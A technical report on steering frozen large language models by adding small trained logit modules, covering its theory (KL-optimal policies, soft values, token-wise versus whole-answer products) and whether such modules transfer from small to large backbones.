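# Adding small trained logit modules to frozen large language models, and whether they transfer from weak models to strong ones

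## How adding logits steers a frozen language model

A logit module is a small neural network, or a pair of them, that changes what a large language model writes without changing the large model's weights. At each step, the large model computes a score for every word or word-piece that could come next. The module scores the same candidates, and the software adds the two sets of scores and uses the sums to choose the next piece of text. The aim is usually to add a skill, such as solving mathematics problems step by step, that would take a lot of compute to train into the large model directly.

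The large model is called the backbone. It is frozen, meaning that training does not change its weights, either because the developers can't afford to tune a model of that size or because its owner does not release the weights. A module of one or two billion parameters is much cheaper to train. It might also steer other backbones, including some far larger than its developers could tune, and how well that works is the main open question about the method.

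### Tokens, logits and softmax

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token is typically a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model outputs one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative, and each is meaningful only relative to the others.

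To get from logits to a choice, the software applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z(v)}}{\sum_u e^{z(u)}}$$

Here $z(v)$ is the logit of token $v$. The software then samples a token from these probabilities or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding), appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

Suppose a backbone's vocabulary has only three tokens, "So", "Wait" and "Thus", and partway through a solution it gives them logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

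Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit multiplies both the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^c$, which cancels, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. A module that adds 1.5 to the logit for "Wait" therefore has the same effect as one that subtracts 1.5 from every other logit. One can also add either raw logits or log-probabilities, because a log-probability is the logit minus a constant that is the same for the whole vocabulary at that step.

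### Adding logits multiplies probabilities

Since $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$, adding a number to a token's logit multiplies its probability by *e* to that number, before softmax rescales everything to sum to one. With a module contributing $m(v)$ to each token, the result is

$$p(v) = \frac{p_b(v)\,e^{\alpha m(v)}}{\sum_u p_b(u)\,e^{\alpha m(u)}}$$

where $p_b$ is the backbone's distribution and $\alpha$ is the guidance weight, the number that multiplies the module's contribution before the addition (some papers write it as lambda). The distribution that comes out is the combined policy. If the module is itself a language model and $m(v)$ is its log-probability, then at a weight of one the combined policy is just the two models' probabilities, multiplied token by token and rescaled.

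Suppose a module adds 1.5 to the logit for "Wait" and nothing to the other two. The logits become 2, 2.5 and 0. In terms of probabilities, the backbone's 0.245 for "Wait" is multiplied by $e^{1.5}$, about 4.48, to give 1.097. The other two are unchanged, and dividing all three by their new total of 1.852 gives 0.359, 0.592 and 0.049, so "Wait" is now more likely than "So". Varying the guidance weight gives the following.

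| Guidance weight | "So" | "Wait" | "Thus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (backbone alone) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.522 | 0.407 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 0.359 | 0.592 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.117 | 0.867 | 0.016 |

Doubling the weight from 1 to 2 squares the multiplier on "Wait", from 4.48 to about 20. The other two tokens lose probability, but "So" stays 7.4 times as likely as "Thus" in every row because the module adds the same amount to both logits. Greedy decoding changes more abruptly, from "So" at any weight below two-thirds to "Wait" at any weight above it.

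### Where the idea came from

This method predates large language models. Hinton (1999), in *Products of Experts*, proposed combining probabilistic models by multiplying their probabilities and renormalising, and noted that statisticians had long averaged opinions on a logarithmic scale. The usual alternative was a mixture, which averages the probabilities. If one model gives a token probability 0.9 and another gives it 0.001, an even mixture gives it about 0.45, whereas in a product the low probability nearly rules it out. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, added in a footnote that a factor need only be positive, not a probability. This matters here because many modules supply a ratio of two models' probabilities, and such ratios do not sum to one.

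For sequential data, Hinton's product covers the whole sequence and renormalises once, while logit addition renormalises at every token. Suppose two models each give tokens A and B a 50% chance. After A, both put 0.9 on the same next token. After B, one puts 0.9 on a token to which the other gives 0.1, and vice versa. A product over whole sequences starts with A 82% of the time, because both models favour the same next token after it. Token-by-token addition starts with A half the time, because the sum doesn't account for later tokens unless training has built their effect into the module's scores.

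Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, brought the product to language-model steering in the form that later work copied. They tuned one small model on text with a wanted attribute and another on text with the unwanted one, then added the first model's logits to the backbone's and subtracted the second's:

$$z_{\text{backbone}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{expert}} - z_{\text{anti-expert}})$$

For the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", a model tuned on toxic comments gives more weight to "her" than to "his", so subtracting its logits shifts the prediction toward "his". With the large expert and anti-expert and a guidance weight of 2.0, the estimated chance that GPT-2 Large would produce toxic text at least once in 25 attempts fell from 52% to about 13%. It fell to 12% when the expert and anti-expert were the smallest GPT-2, so the steering pair could be smaller than the model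 it steered. Steering also made the text somewhat less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to another language model, rose from 25 to 32 with the large pair and to 38 with the small one.

A year later, *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) used no tuning. It subtracted a small model's log-probabilities from a large one's, on the grounds that repetition and drift are worse in small models. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) reused the DExperts equation to imitate tuning in general. Its expert, called the guide in this report, is a small model tuned for the wanted skill, and its anti-expert is the same small model before tuning.

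### Full log-probabilities and logit differences

Current modules add one of two kinds of signal to the backbone's logits. *Universal Reasoner* (UniR; Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) adds the full log-probabilities of its reasoning module, a single small language model. Proxy-tuning and its successors add a logit difference, which is the guide's logits minus those of the same small model before tuning.

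Full log-probabilities reflect all of a language model's habits, including its grammar, favourite phrasings and mistakes, whether or not they relate to the skill. Adding them also changes the output when the module provides no new information. Suppose the backbone and the module both split their probability 0.7 to 0.3 between two tokens. Adding their log-probabilities multiplies the probabilities, giving 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to 0.84 and 0.16. This sharpens the distribution just as halving the sampling temperature (the number that divides the logits before softmax) would. In the difference form, an untuned guide would contribute zero.

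In tests by Kim and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen backbone averaged 33.7 on five mathematics benchmarks by itself, 35.2 with an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model added, and 42.7 once they had trained that small model as a module. With Llama models, the scores were 24.7, 25.5 and 33.3. Training therefore accounts for most of the gain. The gain of about one point from the untrained model may be partly due to sharpening, since the scores come from random sampling rather than greedy decoding, but the comparison cannot separate sharpening from a real contribution. Kim and colleagues train the module while it is attached to a backbone, which supplies the general command of language, so the module does not have to produce good text by itself.

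The logit difference between a small model's tuned and untuned versions contains only what tuning changed. Where tuning changed nothing, the difference is zero or the same constant for every token, so adding it leaves the frozen model's distribution unchanged. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, examined how often this should happen in reasoning by taking 50 solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning and feeding them token by token to untuned models. At every model size they tried, the untuned model's top choice matched the next token more than 95% of the time. The mismatches clustered at words that begin a check, a new approach or backtracking. In their illustration of the method, the difference raises the logit for "instead" but not for "of". This is good evidence that tuning alters few top choices, but weaker evidence that it leaves the rest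 of the distribution unchanged, since a token can lose much of its probability and still rank first.

*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case like the "Wait" in the worked example. Its method, ThinkLogit, steers a 32-billion-parameter backbone with a 1.5-billion-parameter guide tuned to write long chains of reasoning. At one step, the backbone's most likely continuations are "Now" and "We". Adding the logit difference makes "Wait" the most likely, and the backbone goes on to re-examine what it has just written.

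A difference of log-probabilities has its own weakness. It depends only on the ratio of the two models' probabilities, so it can be large even for a very implausible token. Li and colleagues subtracted a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the difference was only 0.0006. The highest difference, 10.6, was for "NetMessage", an absurd continuation of a sentence about Barack Obama's birth. The large model gave it a probability of three in a billion, and the small model gave it far less. Li and colleagues therefore discarded any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model.

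With a module the danger is smaller, because the backbone's own logits stay in the sum, but a high guidance weight can bring it back. Suppose the backbone gives a token a probability of three in a billion, and the module's difference is 10.6 for that token and zero for the rest. At a weight of one, the token's probability rises to about one in ten thousand, which is harmless at most steps, but at a weight of two it rises to 83%. DExperts guards against this by removing the backbone's unlikely tokens before steering, so they can't be chosen at any weight.

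### What the method needs, and how it differs from LoRA and merged weights

Adding logits requires the frozen model's logits for the whole vocabulary at every step, and the ability to choose the next token from the altered scores. Anyone running an open-weight model has both, but commercial APIs have often provided less access. For DExperts, Liu and colleagues could see only GPT-3's top 100 log-probabilities, so they steered only among those 100 tokens. In their proxy-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5, they saw only the top five, and the API could not continue a partial reply, so they were limited to multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers.

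The same position in both models' logit lists must also stand for the same token. This requires a shared vocabulary or a mapping between the two vocabularies, such as the conversion to single bytes in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The module also has to run alongside the backbone for every token generated, which means running two small models for a logit difference or one for a full-log-probability module.

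LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the usual low-compute alternative. It trains small matrices that correct the weight matrices inside a model. The corrections must match those weight matrices in size, which is why Kim and colleagues object that an adapter made for a 3-billion-parameter model cannot be moved to a 14-billion-parameter one. A logit module connects to the backbone only at its output, so only the vocabulary has to match. However, LoRA takes less compute to run, because its user can fold the corrections into the weights after training and run a single model. The two methods also combine well, and Zhang and colleagues used LoRA to refine their guide.

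Weight merging is less similar to logit addition than it looks. One version, task arithmetic, subtracts a model's original weights from its tuned weights and adds the resulting vector to another copy of the same model, sometimes along with vectors for other skills. These additions happen inside a network with nonlinear layers, so their effect on the output can't be read off directly. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, a November 2026 study of merging, adding the full vectors of four specialists kept 42% of their gains on average, with an uncertainty range of 3% to 63%, and lowered general accuracy by 9 points. The model was an encoder that made decisions in a single pass, so these figures may not apply to models that write text.

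Adding logits changes the next-token distribution in a way that can be calculated exactly. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) builds on this by representing each specialist as the ratio of its probabilities to those of a common base model. Where the specialist and the base model agree, the ratio is one and drops out. Knowing the next-token distribution exactly does not guarantee that the finished answer will be better.

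### Weak sources and strong backbones

Weak-to-strong generalisation means that a stronger model ends up better than the weaker source that supervised or guided it. Burns and colleagues studied it in 2023 by training large models on small models' labels, and *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* applies the term to its GPT-3.5 result. The small model in that paper answered 28.4% of questions about recent news correctly before tuning and 37.2% after. GPT-3.5 scored 54.2% alone and 56.5% with the difference between the tuned and untuned small models' logits added, so a guide 17 points worse than the backbone still improved it. Kim and colleagues make the same claim for a module that they trained with a 3-billion-parameter backbone and then attached to one of 14 billion. The larger backbone's average rose from 51.1 to 53.6, a gain of 2.5 points, compared with 9 points on the backbone used in training.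 Improving a stronger backbone is difficult because the module's errors are added with the same weight as its useful corrections, and the backbone has fewer mistakes left to correct and more right answers to spoil. Only measurement can show whether small modules keep helping as backbones grow, and whether the combination beats what either model could do alone.

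## What the theory guarantees, and what it does not

Kim and colleagues support their reasoning module with a theorem and test scores. The theorem comes from reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The theory guarantees that the right additions to the logits exist for one backbone and one reward, but not that a module will suit a second backbone or that adding two modules will serve both of their rewards.

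### The best policy under a KL penalty

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a complete answer and $r(x,y)$ for the answer's reward, which might be 1 if a program finds the final result correct and 0 if not. A model trained for reward alone can drift a long way from normal language, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the backbone:

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_b)$$

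The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the new policy $p$ is from the backbone's distribution $p_b$. It is the average of $\log(p/p_b)$ over the answers that $p$ writes, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The policy with the highest $J$ is

$$p^*(y\mid x) = \frac{p_b(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all answers. To see why, take logs of this formula, solve for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

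$$J(p) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $p$, and it is zero when $p$ equals $p^*$. Any other policy therefore falls short of the best score by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $p^*$. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to treat reward maximisation as a sampling problem.

If a backbone answers a question correctly 20% of the time, setting $\beta$ to 1 multiplies the weight of each correct answer by $e$ and raises the success rate to 40%. The success rate is 65% with $\beta$ at 0.5 and 93% with $\beta$ at 0.25. The correct answers keep the same probabilities relative to one another. With $\beta$ at 0.25 the multiplier is about 55, which makes no practical difference if the backbone's chance of a correct answer is one in a billion.

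Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that the formula also works in reverse. Any tuned model is the optimum for the reward $\beta\log(p_{\text{tuned}}/p_{\text{untuned}})$, with its own untuned version as the backbone. A logit difference gives each token's share of this implicit reward, and they used this to justify adding a small model's logit difference to a large model's logits.

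### Soft values for single tokens

The optimum is a distribution over complete answers, but a language model has to choose one token at a time. Let $s$ stand for the prompt and the text so far, and $v$ for a candidate next token. The probability of $v$ under $p^*$ comes from adding up $p_b\,e^{r/\beta}$ over every answer that begins with $s$ and then $v$. The backbone's probability of that beginning factors out of the sum, which leaves

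$$p^*(v\mid s) \propto p_b(v\mid s)\;\mathbb{E}_{p_b}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid s,v\right]$$

The expectation averages over the ways the backbone itself would finish the answer after $v$. Its logarithm times $\beta$ is the soft Q-value, $Q^*(s,v)$. The best policy therefore adds exactly $Q^*(s,v)/\beta$ to the backbone's logit for each token $v$ at every step.

"Soft" refers to the way the average treats risk. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads to 1 or 0 with equal probability. Both average 0.5, but the risky token's soft value is 0.93 at $\beta$ = 0.1, 0.62 at $\beta$ = 1 and 0.51 at $\beta$ = 10. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the soft value approaches the best attainable reward when $\beta$ is close to zero and the ordinary average when $\beta$ is large. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses the ordinary average, and its objective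 penalises departures from the backbone only at the next token.

Computing a soft value exactly requires accounting for every continuation the backbone might write, which Rohatgi and colleagues note is usually intractable. In practice, developers train a network to approximate soft values.

### The lemma and theorem behind UniR

A UniR module outputs log-probabilities, so Kim and colleagues need to connect these with rewards. Their Lemma A.1 comes from Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, who steer a frozen model with a reward model that has the form of a language model. The lemma is that any reward can be expressed as the log-probability of some distribution over complete answers, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The proof constructs the distribution:

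$$p_m(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Taking logs shows that $\beta\log p_m$ equals $r$ minus a constant that depends only on the prompt, which cancels in $p^*$. This holds as long as the sum is finite, which a limit on answer length ensures. Xu and colleagues also prove that only one such distribution exists for each $\beta$.

A language model's log-probability for an answer is the sum of its log-probabilities for the tokens, so $r/\beta$ equals $\sum_t \log p_m(y_t\mid s_t)$ up to a constant. In Theorem 4.1, Kim and colleagues argue that the module's log-probability for a token is the token's soft value divided by $\beta$, $\log p_m(v\mid s) = Q^*(s,v)/\beta$. In outline, they substitute the sum of log-probabilities into the formula for $p^*$, which becomes a product of backbone and module probabilities over all the tokens. By "matching the terms", they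 conclude that the best next-token policy is proportional to $p_b(v\mid s)\,p_m(v\mid s)$. They then compare this policy with the soft-value formula and identify $\log p_m$ with $Q^*/\beta$. On their conference slides, they go further and describe training the module to maximise reward as "equivalent to learning the optimal soft Q-function".

The equality can hold only up to a constant for each prefix (the text so far), because log-probabilities are never positive, while soft values are never negative when the reward is 0 or 1. Softmax removes this constant, so it doesn't affect the choice of the next token. But the constant differs between prefixes, so one can't use the module's scores to compare two half-finished solutions, as one could with true soft values.

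### Token-by-token and whole-answer products

Matching the terms is a more serious mistake, because it treats a product over whole answers as a product at each token. We can see the problem by replacing one of the models with a reward in the earlier example, where two models agree after A and disagree after B. The backbone still starts with A or B equally often, then writes C 90% of the time after A and 10% after B, and D otherwise. Let $e^{r/\beta}$ be 9 for answers ending in C and 1 for those ending in D.

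The average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the backbone's continuations is 8.2 after A and 1.8 after B, so the best policy starts with A 82% of the time. The lemma's module assigns probability 0.45 to each of AC and BC, and 0.05 to each of AD and BD. It therefore gives A and B equal probability as the first token, and adding its log-probabilities to the backbone's leaves A at 50%.

The discrepancy comes from the normalising factor at each step,

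$$Z(s) = \sum_v p_b(v\mid s)\,p_m(v\mid s)$$

which is large where the two models agree. In the example it is 0.82 after A and 0.18 after B. A whole-answer product keeps these factors, while token-by-token addition divides them out. The two methods coincide only if the factors along an answer multiply to the same number for every answer.

In terms of soft values, the lemma's module averages over the wrong continuations, because its next-token probabilities weight every possible continuation equally, as if the backbone picked tokens at random. With a realistic vocabulary, almost all such continuations are gibberish, and the few correct ones barely affect the average. For answers of a fixed length and $\beta$ = 1, the module would be close to uniform until the last few tokens and would hardly steer the backbone.

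Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, compared the token-by-token product with the whole-text product on real text. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the resulting distributions to look for people who fit both. They scored 200 completions with each product. Compared with the whole-text product, the token-by-token product gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because "a" is a likely next word under both prompts regardless of what follows. As a check, they scored the same completions under a single prompt asking for a favourite physicist and author. The whole-text scores had a correlation of 0.958 with this check, while the token-by-token scores had a correlation of 0.090, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test covers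 only one pair of prompts on a small, old model, but the same problem can arise with other prompts and models.

Their remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, generates several answers in parallel. At each step it multiplies an answer's weight by $Z(s)$, and when the weights become too uneven, it copies heavily weighted answers and drops lightly weighted ones. In the A and B example, half the answers would start with A, with weight 0.82, and half with B, with weight 0.18, which restores the correct proportions. The method converges on the whole-text product as the number of parallel answers grows. Chan and colleagues used ten in their main experiments, which combined full-sized models or prompts. For products, accuracy was mostly higher when the approximation was closer.

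Other developers of these methods acknowledge the shortcut. Mitchell and colleagues say that normalising at each token approximates a sum over whole answers, which they cannot compute. Xu and colleagues switch from the whole-answer formula to next-token sampling, and justify this by citing earlier work on decoding from several models.

### A suitable module exists for any one backbone

The conclusion that Kim and colleagues want survives in a weaker form. Given a backbone and a reward, choose the module

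$$p_m(v\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q^*(s,v)/\beta}}{\sum_u e^{Q^*(s,u)/\beta}}$$

Adding this module's log-probabilities to the backbone's logits gives exactly the best policy, because the denominator is the same for all tokens at that step. In the example, the module gives A a probability of 0.82 at the first step and C a probability of 0.9 at the second. Its log-probabilities for A and B are −0.20 and −1.71, each 2.30 below the true $Q^*/\beta$. However, its log-probability for a complete answer no longer equals the reward. It gives AC a probability of 0.74 and BC only 0.16, although both answers earn the same reward.

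Training can in principle find such a module if it scores answers written by the combined policy, as UniR's training does. The updates then reflect the effect of the module's scores after normalisation at each step. If the objective were $J$ and the module could represent any next-token distribution, the best module would produce $p^*$ without any need to match terms. So suitable scores exist, but a network of one or two billion parameters may be unable to represent them, and training may not find them. Xu and colleagues train their reward model on pairs of better and worse answers with no backbone attached, so their training can't adjust the scores to account for normalisation in the combined policy.

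Sequential Monte Carlo would be the wrong correction for a module trained through the combined policy. The module's scores at the first token already account for the tokens that follow, so weighting by $Z(s)$ would count their effect twice. In the example, this would raise the share of answers starting with A from the correct 82% to 95%.

UniR's training also departs from the theorem's objective. Kim and colleagues set the coefficient on the KL penalty to zero, so they train for reward alone. Any policy that is always correct is then optimal, even if its text is unnatural or its range of solutions is narrow, and $Q^*/\beta$ grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. Nothing in this objective favors $p^*$, although the trained policy may well stay close to the backbone, because the backbone's logits are still in the sum, the training run is finite, and the training algorithm limits each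 update.

A positive coefficient would not have fully restored the theorem either. The penalty in UniR's loss is measured against the initial combined policy, which is the backbone with the untrained module attached. The optimum would then be the untrained module's log-probabilities plus soft values averaged over that policy's continuations. That is a reasonable training target, but it differs from the one in Theorem 4.1. UniR's measured gains do not depend on the theorem, which offers an interpretation of what the module might have learned.

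According to *From r to Q* (2024), every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. A module can therefore be described as a soft Q-function without having learned the values of the intended reward.

### Small errors in long answers

Learned values contain errors, and steering token by token can compound them. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, which the backbone picks at random. An answer succeeds if it never contains *c*. Under the best policy, *a* and *b* are equally likely at each step and *c* never appears. If the estimated value is 10% too high after every *a*, the chance of *a* rises from 50% to 52.4%, which is hard to notice in a short answer. Over 1,000 tokens this adds about 24 extra *a*'s, or 1.5 standard deviations, and over 10,000 tokens about 238, or nearly five standard deviations. The distribution of long answers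 is then almost entirely different from the intended one, although every answer still succeeds.

In the second example, the error also lowers the reward, which is the share of 1s in a string of random bits. With the chosen $\beta$, the best policy writes a 1 about 73% of the time. Suppose the estimated value is correct but lags by one token. It is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it gives both candidates for the next token the same score, so the policy still writes a 1 only 50% of the time.

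Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors do not compound if the estimate is the exact value function for some other reward. For other cases, they propose letting the sampler delete tokens and try again, guided by the same imperfect estimates. For reasoning modules, which steer answers thousands of tokens long, training on the combined policy's own answers should discourage errors that lower reward, like those in the second example, but it does not discourage errors like those in the first.

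### A soft value belongs to one backbone

A complete answer has the same reward whichever model wrote it, so the whole-answer formula would multiply a new backbone's distribution by the same $e^{r/\beta}$. But adding logits requires soft values, which average over what a particular backbone is likely to write next. A new backbone that would continue differently therefore needs different additions to its logits.

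Suppose a model can attempt a problem by a long method or by guessing, and its first token commits it to one of them. A small model succeeds with the long method 10% of the time and a large one 90%. Guessing works 20% of the time for both. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ after each choice is $1 + q(e^{1/\beta}-1)$, where $q$ is the success rate. At $\beta$ = 1, the small model's averages are 1.17 for the long method and 1.34 for guessing, so the long method's logit should fall by 0.14 relative to the guess. The large model's averages are 2.55 and 1.34, so the long method's logit should rise by 0.64.

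| Model whose soft values are used | Long method succeeds | Guess succeeds | Relative logit for long method, $\beta$ = 1 | Relative logit, $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 20% | −0.14 | −0.69 |
| Large | 90% | 20% | +0.64 | +1.50 |

If the large model initially chooses each method half the time, it solves 55% of such problems. Steering its first choice with the small model's values at $\beta$ = 1 would lower this to 53%, while steering with its own values would raise it to 66%. At $\beta$ = 0.1, the figures are 43% and 77%. A module can therefore harm the large model even when training has made it exactly right for the small one.

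Transfer is still possible despite this example, because it needs only that the two models' values favour broadly the same tokens. If the small model had succeeded with the long method 30% of the time, its values would have raised the long method's logit by 0.12, which is too little for the large model but in the right direction. Transfer should be easiest for habits that help at any level of ability, such as putting the result in the format that the checking program expects, and hardest where the best approach depends on what the model can carry out. Kim and colleagues measured a smaller gain on their larger backbone, which is consistent with this, but there are other possible explanations, such as the larger backbone having fewer mistakes to fix.

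Logit differences have the same limitation. Under the small model's implicit reward, the difference between its tuned and untuned log-probabilities at a token is exactly its own soft value divided by $\beta$, minus a constant for the prefix. Adding the difference back to the same small model gives the tuned model, with no renormalising needed. When the difference is added to a large model, it still reflects how the small model would have continued. The approximation that Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, normalising at each token, is therefore equivalent to using the small model's soft values in place of the large model's.

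### Adding two modules

If two modules serve two rewards, the natural aim is the sum of the rewards, $r_1 + r_2$. The correct addition to a token's logit is then the log of the average of $e^{r_1/\beta}\,e^{r_2/\beta}$. Adding the modules' separate soft values gives the log of one average times the other. An average of products equals the product of averages when the two quantities are uncorrelated. In general, adding the values is exact if the ratio

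$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r_1/\beta}e^{r_2/\beta}\mid s,v\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r_1/\beta}\mid s,v\right]\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r_2/\beta}\mid s,v\right]}$$

is the same for every candidate token $v$ at each step, since a common factor disappears in the softmax.

A two-token example shows how this can fail. The backbone picks *a* or *b* at random as the first token, then *c* or *d* at random as the second. With $\beta = 1$, the rewards are as follows.

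| Answer | $e^{r_1}$ | $e^{r_2}$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a c* | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| *a d* | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| *b c* | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.84 |
| *b d* | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.84 |

After *a*, each reward's separate average is 2.5, and the product of the two is 6.25. After *b*, the product is 2.2 times 2.2, or 4.84. The summed modules therefore choose *a* 56% of the time. Yet both answers that start with *b* have a higher total reward than either answer that starts with *a*, and the best joint policy chooses *b* 55% of the time. Starting with *a* can lead to a high value of either reward, but no single continuation earns both. The ratio above is 0.64 after *a* and 1 after *b*. It can also exceed 1. If *c* earned the high value of both rewards after *a*, the true average product would be 8.5, and adding the modules would undervalue *a*.

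Robotics researchers encountered this problem before it arose in language models. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) note that adding the soft Q-functions of two tasks does not generally give the soft Q-function of the combined task. They prove a bound on the resulting loss that depends on how far the two policies diverge, so the loss is small when they agree. In *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018) show that for a weighted average of two rewards, the same average of their soft values is never lower than the true soft value for the averaged reward. They also derive the exact correction, which depends on how much the two policies disagree at later steps.

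Hunt and colleagues' correction works in the example. With each reward at half weight, the averaged soft value is 0.92 for *a* and 0.79 for *b*. After *a*, the first module alone would choose *c* 80% of the time and the second only 20%. The correction for this disagreement is 0.22, which lowers *a* to its true value of 0.69, below *b*. After *b*, the modules agree, so the correction is zero. In a real system the correction is another function to learn, and Hunt and colleagues warn that estimating it becomes much harder with more than two tasks.

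Kim and colleagues list interference between modules as one of UniR's limitations. Kumar and colleagues assume in their exactness theorem that no two specialists depart from the base model at the same step, which excludes cases like this one, where both modules change the second token after *a*.

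## Choosing the form of the module and training it

The best form of module depends mainly on what the developer already has. If someone has released a small model with the wanted skill, along with the version before tuning, the developer can use the difference between the two models' logits without further training. Otherwise the developer has to train a module, and the methods differ in the data they use. UniR trains on questions whose answers a program can check, and GenARM on pairs of answers ranked by people or another model. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary example answers, as in standard fine-tuning.

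| Method | What the developer trains | Data needed | Extra models at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing pair (ThinkLogit) | Nothing | None | 2 |
| Retrained guide (ThinkLogit-DPO) | The guide, by itself | Right and wrong answers from the guide and the backbone | 2 |
| Portable Reward Tuning | One module, attached to a backbone | Example answers | 1 |
| UniR | One module, attached to a backbone | Questions with checkable answers | 1 |
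| GenARM | One module, by itself | Ranked pairs of answers | 1 |

### Using an existing pair of small models

The developer needs a small model tuned for the skill, the exact checkpoint it was tuned from, and a backbone with a matching vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues used R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on long solutions from its large reasoning model, R1. They subtracted the logits of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and left the guidance weight at 1.

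The starting checkpoint determines which skill the difference captures. DeepScaleR-1.5B, another public model, is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B trained further with reinforcement learning. Subtracting R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from it isolates the effect of the reinforcement learning, while subtracting Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B would also include the effect of learning from R1's solutions. Zhang and colleagues isolated the reinforcement learning because their backbone in that test, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had already learned from R1.

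In the main setup, the two small models added 3 billion parameters to the backbone's 32 billion, and the whole system fitted on two 46-gigabyte GPUs. Generation slowed from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second. Fine-tuning all of the backbone's weights would have required an estimated eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the guide, which somebody else had already trained. Reinforcement learning for long reasoning can take thousands of GPU hours even for a model of 1.5 billion parameters.

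An existing pair is therefore the obvious first choice, and a useful baseline for anyone who plans to train a module. Its main drawback is that the guide's developers tuned the guide to work alone, so it may push the backbone away from a correct solution. The user can adjust only when and how strongly the difference applies.

### Retraining the guide on the backbone's errors

ThinkLogit-DPO is meant to fix this by retraining the guide on problems where it and the backbone disagree. Zhang and colleagues took about 5,800 problems from the two hardest levels of the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. For each problem, they sampled five solutions from the guide and five from the backbone, then checked the final answers. The supposedly weak guide was right 65% of the time, compared with 43% for the backbone.

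They then paired right and wrong solutions to the same problem in two ways:

- In a preservation pair, the backbone's short solution is right and the guide's long one is wrong. Training the guide to prefer the backbone's solution should stop it from introducing errors.
- In a correction pair, the guide's long solution is right and the backbone's short one is wrong. Training on these should make the guide push harder where the backbone needs help.

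The combined pool had 11,974 possible preservation pairs and 43,209 possible correction pairs, so a random sample of 10,000 contained roughly 2,200 preservation pairs and 7,800 correction pairs.

The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. For a preferred solution $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(y^+)-R(y^-)\big),\qquad R(y)=\beta\log\frac{p_{\text{guide}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

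where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the guide from before this training. Both values of $R$ start at zero, so the loss starts at 0.69 for every pair. It falls as the guide makes the preferred solution more likely, relative to the reference, than the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and trained for a single pass over the pairs. They used LoRA, so only 78 million parameters changed. The retrained guide then replaces the old one, and the software still subtracts the logits of the original untuned model.

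In their ablations, which remove or replace one part of the method at a time, they sampled eight answers to each of the 40 competition problems in AMC23. The backbone alone scored 57.2.

| How the guide was retrained | Score of the combination |
|---|---|
| Not retrained | 62.2 |
| DPO on preservation and correction pairs | 63.7 |
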